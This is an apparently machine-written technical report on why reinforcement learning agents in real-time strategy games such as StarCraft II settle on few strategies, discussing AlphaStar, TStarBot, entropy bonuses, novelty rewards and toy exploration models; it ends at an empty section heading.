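# Strategy convergence and exploration in reinforcement learning agents for real-time strategy games

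## Strategies in real-time strategy games and how an agent learns them

A real-time strategy (RTS) game is a video game in which players build an economy and an army at the same time and try to destroy one another's bases, all acting at once instead of taking turns. Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft (1998) and its sequel StarCraft II (2010) are the best-known examples, and AI researchers have long used both as test problems. In 2019, DeepMind's program AlphaStar reached the top league of human StarCraft II players. It had first imitated human games and then improved by reinforcement learning, that is, by playing a very large number of games and adjusting itself towards whatever led to wins.

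Reinforcement learning agents often end up using only a few of the strategies that a real-time strategy game allows. This narrowing during training, whether in one agent or a group, is called strategic convergence. It can happen because the agents never found the other strategies or because the other strategies are worse.

### The game

In a one-on-one game of StarCraft, each player starts with a small base and a few workers. The workers gather minerals and gas, which the player spends on more workers, buildings, fighting units and research that improves the units. A player who loses every building loses the game. Actions take time to complete, and the game continues while a player thinks. Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues report in *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* that the first StarCraft advances 24 times a second and that each player can control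 up to 200 units.

Most units have technology prerequisites. In an example from *TStarBot-X* (Han, Xiong and colleagues, 2020), a base building called the Hatchery is enough to produce two ground units, Zerglings and Roaches. A player who wants Hydralisks, which are strong against the flying Mutalisks, must first turn the Hatchery into a Lair and then add a Hydralisk den. Each step uses resources that could have bought Zerglings straight away.

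Those are units of the Zerg, one of three playable sides, called races. The Zerg are insect-like creatures whose units are cheap, weak and quick to produce. The Protoss, an alien warrior caste, build fewer, stronger and more expensive units. The Terrans are humans whose versatile units fall between the two. The races share almost no units or buildings, so a player needs different plans for playing as each race and for playing against it.

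A player sees only the parts of the map near their own units and buildings. The rest is hidden by what players call the fog of war. To learn what the opponent is building, a player has to scout by sending a unit to look. In *StarCraft*, a history of how people have played the game, Dor (2024) describes multiplayer as a contest in anticipating what the opponent is doing and choosing one's own strategy accordingly.

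The central trade-off is what to spend money on and when. A rush is an attack in the first minutes with whatever cheap units are available. An economic opening puts the early money into workers and a second base, which leaves few soldiers now but allows many more later. A player can also build defences and wait. The game-design essay *Designing Strategy* explains that a rush usually beats an economic opening, an economic opening beats defence, and defence beats a rush. It also cautions against taking this triangle too literally, because players in real games mix all three strategies and shift between them.

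### Strategy and unit control

Ontañón and colleagues divide play into three levels by how far ahead the player plans. Strategy covers technology, army composition and the order of construction, over about three minutes. Tactics covers where groups of units go and how they meet the enemy, over about thirty seconds. Reactive control means handling single units in a fight, over about one second. In their example of a rush, deciding to rush is strategy, surrounding the enemy when the attack arrives is tactics, and making each unit hit and retreat in turn is reactive control. Players call the strategy end of this scale macro and the reactive control end micro.

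In this report, a strategy is a plan for a whole game that covers what to build, in what order, and when to attack. A build order is the sequence in which a player constructs the first buildings and units. Unit control is everything a player does with units during a fight.

A win rate reflects both unit control and planning. An agent with excellent unit control can win with a poor plan, and then has little reason to look for a better one. AlphaStar's developers capped its actions per minute to keep its speed roughly human. When they loosened the cap in a test, the agent unexpectedly got weaker. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) suggests that the agent may have spent its effort on refining fights instead of learning varied strategies. That is a guess, but it shows why an agent's strength alone reveals little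 about its range of plans.

Some agents have separate components for strategy and execution. *Constrained Command-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Bandit Strategy Selection in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Leenders, Lindelauf and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in which a strategist issues commands and an executor moves the units. A full set of commands specifies the economy, army composition, military posture and use of workers, which gives 4 × 6 × 4 × 2 = 192 combinations. Not all of these produced different play. An order to build only heavy units raised their share of the new army from 0 to 100 per cent. An order to go on the offensive had no effect on the army's position, even though the executor had met that order's success criterion 79 per cent of the time in late training. Counting command combinations can therefore overstate the number of strategies an agent has.

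### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement learning agent chooses actions using a policy, a function that gives the probability of each action in each situation. In all the systems discussed here, the policy is a neural network. The agent draws an action according to these probabilities, the game advances, and at some point the agent receives a numerical reward. AlphaStar's basic reward, given only at the end of the game, is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.

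Training then changes the network's parameters, written θ, so that the expected total reward J goes up. The standard way of doing this is the policy gradient. Huang, Ontañón and colleagues (2021), in *Gym-μRTS*, give its simplest form:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\; G_t\right]$$

Here π_θ(a_t | s_t) is the probability that the policy assigned to the action a_t the agent took in situation s_t, and G_t is the reward the agent collected from then on. Moving the parameters along the gradient of the logarithm makes that action more likely. After the agent plays some games, the update makes each action it took more likely in proportion to the reward that followed.

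The formula averages over games that the current policy plays, so an action that the policy never takes contributes nothing to the average. If the only reward is the final result, with no discount for delay, G_t is the same for every action in a game. A win then makes all of that game's actions more likely, including the mistakes, and only the average over many games separates good actions from bad ones. Most working systems reduce this noise by subtracting a predicted result from G_t, so that an action becomes more likely only if the result was better than predicted.

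Many systems, including AlphaStar, also add an entropy bonus during training, which is a small reward for spreading probability more evenly across actions. Entropy is zero when one action is certain and highest when all are equally likely, so the bonus keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. The bonus applies to single actions, though, so an agent can vary its clicks a good deal and still follow the same plan every game.

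The agent also needs an opponent. In self-play, it plays against its current self. When the opponents are fixed, they are effectively part of the learner's environment. As Han and colleagues note, ordinary reinforcement learning can then search for a best response, which is the policy that scores highest against that opponent or mixture of opponents.

### A game with three strategies

Suppose players could choose only a rush, an economic opening or defence, and had to choose without scouting. The table, called a payoff matrix, gives invented win rates for the row player.

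| | against rush | against economy | against defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rush | 50% | 90% | 30% |
| Economy | 10% | 50% | 70% |
| Defence | 70% | 30% | 50% |

Rush beats economy, economy beats defence, and defence beats rush, so the game is non-transitive and no strategy is best. A learner that always switches to the best response to its last opponent therefore cycles from rush to defence to economy and back to rush. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), a plain-language account of the project, describes the same cycle in rock-paper-scissors and compares it to an agent chasing its own tail.

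A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player and possibly mixed, in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Here the equilibrium is a mixture of rush in 25 per cent of games, economy in 25 per cent and defence in 50 per cent. Against that mixture, every choice wins half the time. Rush, for instance, wins 0.25 × 50 + 0.25 × 90 + 0.5 × 30 = 50 per cent of games. Defence gets the largest share because rush beats economy so often that frequent defence is needed to counter it.

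Exploitability is how much a best-responding opponent can gain against a policy, compared with equilibrium play. An agent that always rushes loses 70 per cent of its games to a defender, so its exploitability is 20 percentage points. An agent that always plays for economy has an exploitability of 40 points. An agent that picks each strategy a third of the time still has an exploitability of almost 7 points, because a pure rush beats it 56.7 per cent of the time.

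If a fourth strategy loses to each of the other three more often than it wins, the equilibrium gives it no weight, and an agent that never plays it is missing nothing. If the agent instead never discovers defence, its table has only two of the original three strategies, and a constant rush is the equilibrium. The exploitability of a constant rush is zero on that smaller table but still 20 points in the full game. In both cases, the agent's records contain the same kind of information: one or more strategies it does not use, and a calculation that gives it no reason to use them.

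In practice, nobody has a payoff matrix covering every StarCraft strategy, so researchers fill one with the agents they have trained. Vinyals and colleagues computed an equilibrium over the agents saved during AlphaStar's training, which numbered almost 900 by the end, and called the result the mixture of the least exploitable players. It is the least exploitable mixture against those agents, but a strategy that none of them learned could not affect it.

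### The size of the search in StarCraft II

AlphaStar chooses what kind of action to take, which units should take it, where to aim it and when to act next. Vinyals and colleagues estimate that there are about 10^26 possible combinations of these choices at each step. A game lasts around ten minutes and takes thousands of such actions, and the agent receives the result only at the end.

Ontañón and colleagues give an even larger estimate for the first StarCraft, between 10^50 and 10^200 options at each moment, because they count the combinations of separate orders that all units could receive at once, whereas AlphaStar issues one order at a time to a group. These figures count actions rather than strategies, and many of the 10^26 actions differ only in details, such as a target a few steps to the left, and lead to nearly the same play. The search is hard because a new strategy needs a long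 series of decisions that fit together, and a win or loss thousands of actions later gives little indication of which ones mattered. DeepMind judged in 2019 that even a strong self-play system had almost no chance of finding successful strategies in this space without some prior knowledge.

### The main systems

AlphaStar plays all three races. DeepMind trained it in a league, a growing pool of current and frozen agents that play against one another. Twelve agents learned in parallel for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's specialised chips. The three final agents, one per race, were rated above 99.8 per cent of ranked human players on the official server.

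In 2020, the Chinese company Tencent built TStarBot-X by reimplementing and then modifying AlphaStar's methods, using much less computing power. It plays only Zerg against Zerg on a single map. After 57 days of training, it won 35 of 36 games against four expert players, two of them at Grandmaster level.

ROA-Star, also from Tencent, followed in 2023. In *A Robust and Opponent-Aware League Training Method for StarCraft II*, Huang, Wu and colleagues changed how the league searches for weaknesses and trained the agent to infer what its opponent is doing. The agent won 32 of 60 games against three professional Protoss players, ranked 19th, 25th and 39th in the world for that race. That record is closer to parity than to the superhuman performance the paper claims.

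MicroRTS is a small game made for research. It has workers, a base, a barracks and three kinds of soldier (light, heavy and ranged), and a common map is a grid of 16 by 16 squares. For the *Gym-μRTS* experiments, Huang and colleagues turned off fog of war, so both players saw everything. One limitation of this setup is that an agent has no need to scout. Their best agent took about 60 hours to train on one machine with one graphics card, so a researcher can repeat a training run many times, which is rarely possible in StarCraft II.

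### Three meanings of "narrow"

The word "narrow" can describe a single policy that plays one strategy, with the same opening and units in every game, or a whole league whose members play few strategies between them. A league can be broad even if every member is narrow, as when twelve specialists each know a different strategy. Han and colleagues therefore consider the two separately, asking how many strategies appear across the league and how many counter-strategies the main agent (the one finally used) has against them.

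A policy is also narrow if it does not change its strategy when the opponent does. An agent could look varied by choosing its strategy at random before each game, using the equilibrium mixture from the table. But in a game with scouting, it would continue an economic opening even when the opponent was clearly preparing a rush. Huang and colleagues, the ROA-Star team, criticize AlphaStar for this. They report that in the replays DeepMind published, AlphaStar rarely scouts effectively and loses easily to uncommon strategies such as the cannon rush, in which a Protoss player builds gun towers beside the enemy base. They describe what they saw in the replays but do not give a rate.

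Leenders and colleagues built their MicroRTS system to respond in this sense, with a strategist that picks new commands as it learns more about the opponent. They compared it with an ordinary agent trained on the same budget against the same kind of league. Against the two strongest opponents that neither had met in training, their system won 97 and 34 per cent of games, while the ordinary agent won 55 and 1 per cent. The system's executor had also practised many different commands, so some of the gain may come from a wider repertoire rather than a readiness to switch.

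## What trained agents have been seen to play

### Zerg agents and early attacks

Tencent's researchers saw a learning agent settle on one opening before AlphaStar existed. *TStarBots* (2018) describes the agent, TStarBot1, which learned to play Zerg against Zerg by fighting the game's built-in computer opponents, with no human games to imitate. It chose from ready-made orders, such as constructing a particular building or attacking a particular zone, and could order the most advanced Zerg units. After a day or two of training, it won at least 90 per cent of its games against every built-in opponent except the hardest, which it beat 81 per cent of the time.

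TStarBot1 did much worse against people, winning 2 of 11 games in an informal test against players in the middle ranks. It lost consistently once a player noticed that it preferred the Zergling rush, though in some games it built up its economy before attacking. The rush was enough to beat Tencent's other agent, TStarBot2, every time, because TStarBot2's hand-written rules included no defence against it.

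Two years later, Han and colleagues rebuilt AlphaStar's league as a baseline for their own system. This baseline, the AlphaStar Surrogate, had one main agent and four exploiters, which train to find weaknesses in the other agents. It generated games at 1/73 of AlphaStar's speed and learned from them at 1/30 of the speed. Its agents started from a network trained to imitate 309,571 human games of Zerg against Zerg.

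In several repetitions, the Surrogate's main agent converged within a few days to one of two early attacks, a Zergling rush or a Roach push. The agent kept getting stronger as its strategy narrowed. The exploiters also played narrowly, using only a small part of the Zerg's units, buildings and upgrades on the last day of a week-long run.

For the Surrogate, Han and colleagues also used a network about a seventh the size of AlphaStar's and trained it on one race and one map, so their result does not establish what AlphaStar's method does at full scale. They do not report how many times they repeated the training or how often each attack came to dominate. Still, the league did not stay varied even though every run began with an imitation of varied human play.

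AlphaStar's Zerg agent played similarly. DeepMind published replays of its games against people on the official server, and Han and colleagues counted the units in them. Against other Zerg players, the agent built only Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers (an upgraded form of the Roach) and Queens, which defend the base and help it produce units faster. All four are available from a Hatchery, so the agent used no units that require a Lair or its upgrade, the Hive. It built a few other units against Terran and Protoss opponents.

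The sample is small, as DeepMind's final Zerg agent played 30 of these games, spread over all three opposing races. Unit counts also don't show timing, and a player can attack with Roaches and Ravagers early or after a long build-up. Han and colleagues add that the figures may reflect what AlphaStar happened to encounter in training.

It is also hard to tell how much the narrow play hurt performance. The Zerg agent had the lowest rating of the three, 5,835 against 6,048 for Terran and 6,275 for Protoss, but the gap could have other causes. Its opponents did not know they were facing AlphaStar, so they could not prepare for its habits as TStarBot1's opponents did. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these matches do not directly measure how well AlphaStar would hold up under repeated play.

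### What viewers saw in AlphaStar's games

Experienced StarCraft viewers formed a similar opinion from watching the replays. In an online debate that began in early November 2019, one of them argued that AlphaStar had a few solid builds for each race, executed them at Grandmaster level and rarely adapted to the opponent. Its Zerg agents had settled on early attacks that are easy to stop if the defender expects them. The critic thought this had also weakened AlphaStar's Terran and Protoss agents, because they had never practised against a Zerg that plays for the late game. AlphaStar played too few rated games against each race to test this.

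Five games at Blizzard's convention that month offered some support. AlphaStar played Serral, the 2018 world champion, who plays Zerg, and won four. It won three as Protoss, through a strong economy and very precise unit control, although it left gaps between its buildings and in one game lost an entire army after building the wrong units. In its one game as Zerg, it attacked early and narrowly won. In its one game as Terran, it built units suited to stopping an early Zerg attack, and it kept building them until it lost, even after Serral reached the late game and began destroying its armies with stronger units.

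The score is weak evidence, because Serral had to play without his own equipment and settings. Another player reportedly won seven games out of ten under the same conditions. The Terran game is more informative, but it is only one game. In it, the agent kept to a failing plan. It may have had no better plan, or had one but failed to detect that it was time to switch.

One viewer said that AlphaStar scouted for enemy units but never for buildings, which reveal what an opponent is going to make. He withdrew the claim after members of the AlphaStar team showed a game in which the agent checked whether its opponent had a Lair. The team did agree that scouting was one of the agent's weaker skills.

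Much of the debate was about whether the learning method was to blame. According to the critic, AlphaStar cannot reason that "if I do this, they will do that", and improves only because training replaces agents that respond poorly to a strategy with agents that respond better. The critic concluded that exploring as many strategies as people do would take more computing power than even DeepMind could afford.

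Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, disagreed, arguing that causal reasoning is one more kind of computation and that training could eventually produce it, though this might take a very long time. He cited DeepMind's Go programs, whose networks play at a professional level even without searching ahead and handle positions that never came up in training. Another commenter objected that those networks had learned from a search through continuations, so their training had in effect covered many lines that nobody played. That kind of search is impractical in StarCraft because of the number of possible actions and the fog of war. Christiano replied that the search might make training ten times faster but did not change what a network could learn.

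Both sides agreed that AlphaStar's play had gaps but disagreed about whether more training of the same kind would fill them, so more replays would not settle the disagreement.

### Signs of a wider range

After imitating human games, and before any reinforcement learning, AlphaStar's networks could build every unit in the game, though building a unit is much easier than winning with it. They also played differently from one game to the next. Vinyals and colleagues do not make either claim about the final agents.

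The league as a whole was more varied than its main agents. Vinyals and colleagues tracked what the Protoss agents built during training and found that the exploiters quickly tried different combinations of units, while the main agents did not. In matches between league members, about three million rock-paper-scissors cycles with win rates of at least 70 per cent involved at least one exploiter, and only about 200 involved main agents alone. Among the main agents, newer versions tended to beat older ones.

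*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) describes the eleven games that an early version of AlphaStar played against the professionals TLO and MaNa. DeepMind used a different agent in each game, and training had given each agent an incentive to use its own set of units. The professionals could therefore face a new strategy in every game, as they might against one versatile player, even if each agent knew only one strategy.

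A Grandmaster who played TStarBot-X, the agent that Han and colleagues built after the Surrogate, reported that "it can play with diverse strategies across matches". Some of that variety came from the researchers. In half of the games, they gave the agent a summary of a strategy from a human game, picked at random from a list of 25. In the other half, the agent chose its own strategy.

A separate test without these summaries is better evidence. Han and colleagues had the main agent play 100 games against each of several specialists. Against flying Mutalisks, it built many Hydralisks. Against Lurkers, which attack from underground, it built more Overseers, which can detect them. It answered a rush of Zerglings and Banelings (exploding units) with the same units. So this agent changed its army to suit its opponent, but it had help with two of these responses. During training, the researchers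 used hand-written rules to encourage it to prepare to build Hydralisks when it saw flying units and to make Overseers when it saw Lurkers.

The same agent, TStarBot-X, preferred Roaches, Zerglings and Ravagers when it played a copy of itself, almost exactly the army that AlphaStar's Zerg agent built. Anyone who had watched only those games might have concluded that TStarBot-X could not use Hydralisks. AlphaStar's unit counts come from games against people, who probably gave it more varied problems, but the counts also don't show what else the agent could have done.

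### Never found, forgotten or rejected

A strategy can be missing from an agent's play for three reasons:

- **Never found:** no version of the agent played the strategy well enough to learn what it was worth.
- **Forgotten:** an earlier version could play it, and it would still be useful, but the current agent has lost the ability.
- **Rejected:** the agent learned to play it competently and dropped it because other strategies won more often.

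The final agent's games look the same in all three cases. Telling the cases apart requires training records and new games against opponents that play the missing strategy.

| | What the training games contain | What happens when a capable opponent uses the strategy against the final agent |
|---|---|---|
| Never found | No attempts, or only clumsy ones | The opponent may win or lose |
| Forgotten | Competent play that later disappears | An old copy of the agent does well with it |
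| Rejected | Competent play that later disappears | Even a well-trained specialist does badly with it |

A few failed attempts reveal little about a strategy's strength, so the training games have to include competent play of it. If an agent builds three Mutalisks, sends them into the enemy's defences and loses, it has learned only that Mutalisks lose games when used badly. A strategy that an agent never found may be weak.

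The most likely explanation for TStarBot1 is that it never found the alternatives. *TStarBots* suggests two causes consistent with this: the built-in opponents used only a few strategies, and simple random exploration rarely reaches units that first require a long series of buildings.

The Surrogate is harder to classify because its starting network had already learned from human games. Han and colleagues suspected that it explored too little. Rejection of other strategies does not explain the result well on its own, since repeated runs ended in two different attacks. When they added exploiters that specialised in particular human strategies, the main agent did better than the Surrogate's after the same week of training on the same hardware. The Surrogate's main agent had therefore not settled on the best play possible with that much training. The experiment does not show whether it had forgotten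 the other strategies or had never learned to use them well.

Comparing only a few repeated runs can mislead. *PopGen* (2026) trained policies on a cooperative task in which two players had to meet at one of four landmarks. Each of five runs trained four policies from different random starting points. In one run, all four policies settled on the western landmark, and that run alone would have suggested that west was the best choice. In another run, each policy settled on a different landmark.

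*When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tested language models on games and found that stronger players often keep to fewer lines of play, as one would expect if they are discarding bad ones. But some models became very repetitive while still playing far from perfectly, so discarding bad lines could not fully explain why they played so few. This reasoning is harder to apply to StarCraft, where nobody knows what perfect play looks like.

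There is some evidence against forgetting in AlphaStar. Vinyals and colleagues calculated the league's equilibrium mixture throughout training and found that it gave most of the weight to recent agents. One agent entered the mixture when it was created on day 20 and dropped out five days later, when newer agents dominated it completely. If the newer agents had forgotten how to handle old strategies, older agents would have kept more of the weight. Agents trained by self-play alone forgot more.

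That calculation covers only strategies that somebody in the league played. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020), which analysed the same league's results, cautions that those results describe the games AlphaStar's training produced and not necessarily StarCraft II itself, because each agent learned by trying to beat the earlier ones. The same limit applies to strategies the agents tried and rejected. If no Zerg agent in the league played well in the late game, a Terran agent could have tried late-game units, found them a waste of resources and dropped them, even though they would have helped against Serral.

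Strong human players also practise only a few openings for each match-up and drop those that opponents learn to punish, so a short list of openings does not prove that a player has explored too little. A strategy's absence from professional play also does not prove that it is weak. AlphaStar habitually built more workers than its bases needed, apparently as insurance against raids, and players discussed the idea widely in early 2019. By one follower's count, no professional had adopted it for that purpose after almost two years and about a thousand games in Korea's top league. Many may have tested it and found it wasteful, but match records alone do not show how many tried it.

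## Why trial and error settles on an early strategy

An agent that is good at one strategy usually does worse when it first tries another. Vinyals and colleagues give an example from StarCraft II, in which an agent has learned to build ground units and control them well in fights. If it now builds air units, it loses more often because it spends money on units that it cannot yet use. Training therefore makes it build air units less often, so it gets less practice with them and keeps losing when it tries them.

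Some strategies are easier to improve than others, so the agent concentrates on those. A strategy that needs more practice then looks weaker and weaker because the agent has stopped practicing it. DeepMind calls this a vicious cycle. The policy update uses only a strategy's current results, not the results it might get after a thousand more games.

### Why random actions rarely find a new strategy

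An agent can't practise a strategy until it has carried it out at least once. To use Hydralisks, it must first get a Lair and a Hydralisk den. Han and colleagues estimate that an agent makes a key decision such as starting the Lair only about once in thousands of steps. Their agents spent a lot of training time discovering such simple requirements until the researchers added hand-written rules.

Suppose a new strategy needs ten specific decisions, and the policy has a 5 per cent chance of making each one at the right moment. If the decisions are independent, the chance of making all ten is 0.05¹⁰, or about 1 in 10¹³. TStarBot-X played about 25.7 million training games in 57 days. The full sequence would appear in roughly one of every 400,000 training runs of that size.

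More randomness helps only a little. Doubling each decision's chance to 10 per cent makes the sequence a thousand times more likely, but it would still appear only about once in 10 billion games. The added randomness also disrupts the thousands of other actions in the game. If each decision had a 50 per cent chance, as it might after the agent had imitated human games, the sequence would appear about once in 1,000 games.

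The calculation underestimates the agent's chances because the agent may get several tries at each decision and may win with only part of the plan. But ten correct decisions only produce the air units, and the agent must still learn to fight with them, which lowers its chances.

The same difficulty arises in Generals.io, a much simpler real-time strategy game played on a grid, in which a player wins by capturing the opponent's base. The bases are at least 17 steps apart, and an untrained policy rarely finds the enemy's by chance. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) reports that training on the full-size game from the start was therefore not effective. The researchers instead began with bases 2 to 6 steps apart and moved them further apart in stages as the agent improved.

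In *Data-Augmented Game Starts for Accelerating Self-Play Exploration in Imperfect Information Games*, Lanier, Monette and colleagues (2026) describe games like StarCraft as a few strategic choices separated by long stretches of coordinated control. They attribute much of the difficulty to reaching the situations where a strategic choice matters, and less to making the choice.

### A model with two strategies

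A toy model with invented numbers shows what can happen after an agent has found a second strategy. Before each game, the agent chooses between a rush and an air strategy. The rush always wins 60 per cent of its games. The air strategy wins 20 per cent at first, improves steadily over its first 1,000 games, and then stays at 75 per cent, so it is the better choice in the long run.

The agent chooses by softmax, a function that turns scores into probabilities. With two options, only the difference between their scores matters. If x is the score of air minus the score of the rush, the probability of choosing air is

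$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, the policy gradient is

$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = p\,(1-p)\,(q - 0.60)$$

where q is the air strategy's current win rate. After each game, the agent changes x by 0.02 times this amount. (The model uses the average update and ignores luck in single games.) The share of air games falls as long as q is below 0.60. The factor p also makes the updates small when the agent rarely plays air, so a rare strategy recovers slowly even after it has become the better one.

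The air strategy matches the rush after 727 air games, but it has lost share by then and regains its starting share only after 1,833 air games in total. This total is the same for every starting share, but an agent that seldom plays air takes far longer to reach it.

| Starting share of air | Lowest share | Total games until air regains its starting share |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.5% | 8,900 |
| 20% | 1.7% | 50,000 |
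| 10% | 0.7% | 124,000 |
| 5% | 0.3% | 273,000 |

In a training run of 100,000 games, an agent returns to playing air as often as it did at the start only if it started above about 12 per cent. Air now wins 75 per cent of the time and the rush 60 per cent, but an agent that starts by playing air in 10 per cent of its games ends the run playing it in 1.3 per cent, so its games would look like those of an agent that had rejected air.

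The 12 per cent threshold depends on the invented numbers, and a longer run would lower it. The model also favours the air strategy, because skill never fades. A real network changes with every update, so an agent that plays air once in 150 games may lose its skill at it between attempts, in which case air might never catch up.

### What an entropy bonus changes and costs

In the toy model, adding an entropy bonus of strength β changes the gradient to

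$$p\,(1-p)\,(q - 0.60 - \beta x)$$

The new term pulls x towards zero, where both strategies are equally likely. While air still wins only 20 per cent of games, x cannot fall below −0.40/β. The agent therefore keeps practising air, whose share cannot drop below 1.8 per cent with β = 0.1 or 12 per cent with β = 0.2.

The bonus also keeps the agent from always playing air once air is better. With β = 0.2, the fully trained agent plays air in 68 per cent of games and wins 70 per cent overall, whereas always playing air would win 75 per cent. With β = 0.1, the agent wins 72 per cent.

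Developers can partly avoid this drawback by reducing the bonus during training, but the pace matters. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (2025) describes this problem in an agent for Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces. Reducing a similar pull towards randomness too quickly made the agent improve fast at first, but its entropy collapsed and it had little capacity left to learn. Reducing the pull too cautiously left the agent's play underdeveloped.

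The best strength for the entropy bonus varies by game, and common defaults may be too low. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (2025) found the lowest average exploitability with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. In the card game Big 2, entropy fell steadily without a bonus. A coefficient of 0.05 gave the best play and larger ones made it worse, according to *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (2026).

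The toy model applies the bonus to a single choice between two reasonable strategies. In a real-time strategy game, the bonus applies to every action, and most sequences of actions are useless. Maidment, Lanier and colleagues (2026), in *EMAgnet*, built a small game with this property, a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal payoffs in which a player chooses by walking to one of three squares on a grid. A player who is not on one of them when time runs out forfeits, which is worse than losing.

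A strong entropy bonus made the agent wander, so it kept forfeiting. Once the researchers reduced the bonus enough for the agent to reach the squares reliably, the bonus was too weak to make the agent try all three. The agent settled near a single choice, although the game's equilibrium is a mixed strategy.

Maidment and colleagues got better results by pulling the policy towards a running average of its own past parameters instead of towards equal probabilities. As the agent learned to stop forfeiting, the average gradually stopped favouring forfeits, but it kept traces of each of the agent's earlier choices. Averaged over 24 runs, this method converged within 2 million steps. With a steadily reduced entropy bonus, the agent learned almost nothing for about 7 million steps. The running average can preserve a strategy the agent has already played, but it contains no trace of strategies the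 agent has never tried.

There is less evidence from full strategy games. *Artificial Generals Intelligence* (2025) reports that an earlier Generals.io agent settled on an overly aggressive strategy in self-play. Straka and colleagues gave their later agent an entropy bonus to keep it from settling early on narrow strategies. They compared three schedules for reducing the bonus and the learning rate, running each once, and the resulting agents were about equally strong. The comparison does not measure how much the bonus widened the agent's range of strategies.

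### Competition from unit control

The rush never improves in the toy model, but a StarCraft agent can keep getting better at its usual strategy by controlling its units more precisely. If better control raised the rush's win rate from 60 to 80 per cent, the air strategy would remain the worse choice even at its full 75 per cent. Better control also brings quick rewards because it helps in the games the agent is already playing.

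An experiment with AlphaStar's action limit may show this effect. The normal limit is 22 non-duplicate actions in any five seconds. Vinyals and colleagues trained agents under different limits and rated them on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player.

| Limit, relative to AlphaStar's | Elo |
|---|---|
| 0% (no actions) | 0 |
| 10% | 1,145 |
| 25% | 1,419 |
| 50% | 1,536 |
| 100% | 1,540 |
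| 200% | 1,411 |
| No limit | 1,392 |

The agent lost only 4 points with half the original limit on its action rate, but 129 points with double the limit. An agent with a higher limit can still act slowly, so a perfect learner should have done no worse when the limit was doubled.

Vinyals and colleagues guessed that the faster agents refined fights instead of learning varied strategies, and their method of measuring strength gives this some support. The test opponents included agents trained to follow particular human strategies, such as a cannon rush or early flying units, so an agent that could counter only a few strategies would have lost rating points. But the ratings do not show what the agents built. Each agent also had the same amount of training, on one map and only in Protoss against Protoss. A faster agent has more possible ways to act and may have needed longer to learn them. Comparing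 the range of strategies at each speed limit, and training the faster agents for longer, would help separate the two explanations.

### Rewards for novelty

Researchers have also tried rewarding agents directly for exploring. *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation* (2026) sorts these rewards into three families. Curiosity rewards are given for experiences that the agent predicts badly or learns from. Entropy rewards, unlike the entropy bonus on actions, are given for visiting rarely seen states. Competence rewards are given for having control over what happens next.

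The simplest version counts. An agent that has seen an observation N times before might receive a bonus of 1/√(N + 1) for seeing it again, so the first sighting earns 1 and the hundredth earns 0.1. Exact counts are of little use in a game where the same screen almost never appears twice. Random network distillation, which *Self-supervised network distillation* (2023) explains, uses two neural networks instead. One has fixed random parameters and turns each state into a list of numbers. The other learns to predict those numbers, and the agent's bonus is the squared error:

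$$r_t = \lVert \Phi^{T}(s_t) - \Phi^{P}(s_t) \rVert^2$$

Here Φᵀ is the fixed network and Φᴾ the predictor. The error tends to be small for familiar states and large for new ones. Over time, the predictor becomes accurate almost everywhere, so the bonus fades.

A count bonus shrinks with use, which is a problem for a strategy that needs a lot of practice. Suppose the agent in the toy model receives a bonus for each air game but has already played the rush too often to earn one for it. To keep air from ever losing share, the bonus must cover the gap between the two win rates throughout the first 727 air games. Because the bonus initially shrinks faster than the gap, the bonus for the first air game would have to be worth just over four wins. A reward that large could easily distract the agent from winning.

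A more basic problem with novelty rewards is that an agent can reach new states without trying a new strategy. Twenty Zerglings that can each stand in any of 100 places have 100²⁰, or 10⁴⁰, possible arrangements. An agent could collect novelty rewards for a very long time by moving these Zerglings around, without ever building a Lair.

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026) prove in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* that intrinsic rewards can favour uninformative behaviour even in an agent that maximizes them perfectly. In their example, a machine has an alarm that may ring one day, and the agent must choose between two modes at the start. One mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then leaves the machine's display blank. The other keeps the display showing random digits and colours, which follow a known rule and so teach the agent nothing. Over any period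 of at least 64 steps, every policy that maximizes their count-based bonus chooses the random display. Rewards for surprise and for control over future observations lead to the same choice.

Trained agents have similar problems. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that early in training, practical count-based methods tend to give large rewards for random or uninformative states. In *From Curiosity to Competence* (2025), agents seeking novelty sometimes got stuck moving back and forth between a few states. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (2025) compared rewards in the open-world game Crafter, using 13 agents for each reward. Agents rewarded for the game's own achievements did better on most of the five exploration measures than agents rewarded for entropy or information gain. A reward designed around the game can therefore produce more exploration than a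 general one, but its designer has to know in advance which achievements matter.

There is little direct evidence on whether novelty rewards widen an agent's choice of strategy in a full real-time strategy game. *Episodic Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Curiosity-Driven Exploration* (2021) tested curiosity in StarCraft II, but only in battles between ready-made armies, such as five Marines against six. The agents could move, attack, stop or do nothing, but they could not build, so the results concern unit control.

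More recent work on other long games suggests using curiosity alongside other methods. *GameBoyWorlds* (2026) concludes that curiosity alone cannot complete Game Boy games, and uses it to search for interesting stretches of play. After each round of exploration, the next agent earns rewards only for states that earlier agents did not find. *SuS* (2026) proposes rewarding changes in an agent's strategy as well as new states, but it was tested on language models solving mathematical problems, so it is not known whether it works in StarCraft.

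### Exploring whole strategies

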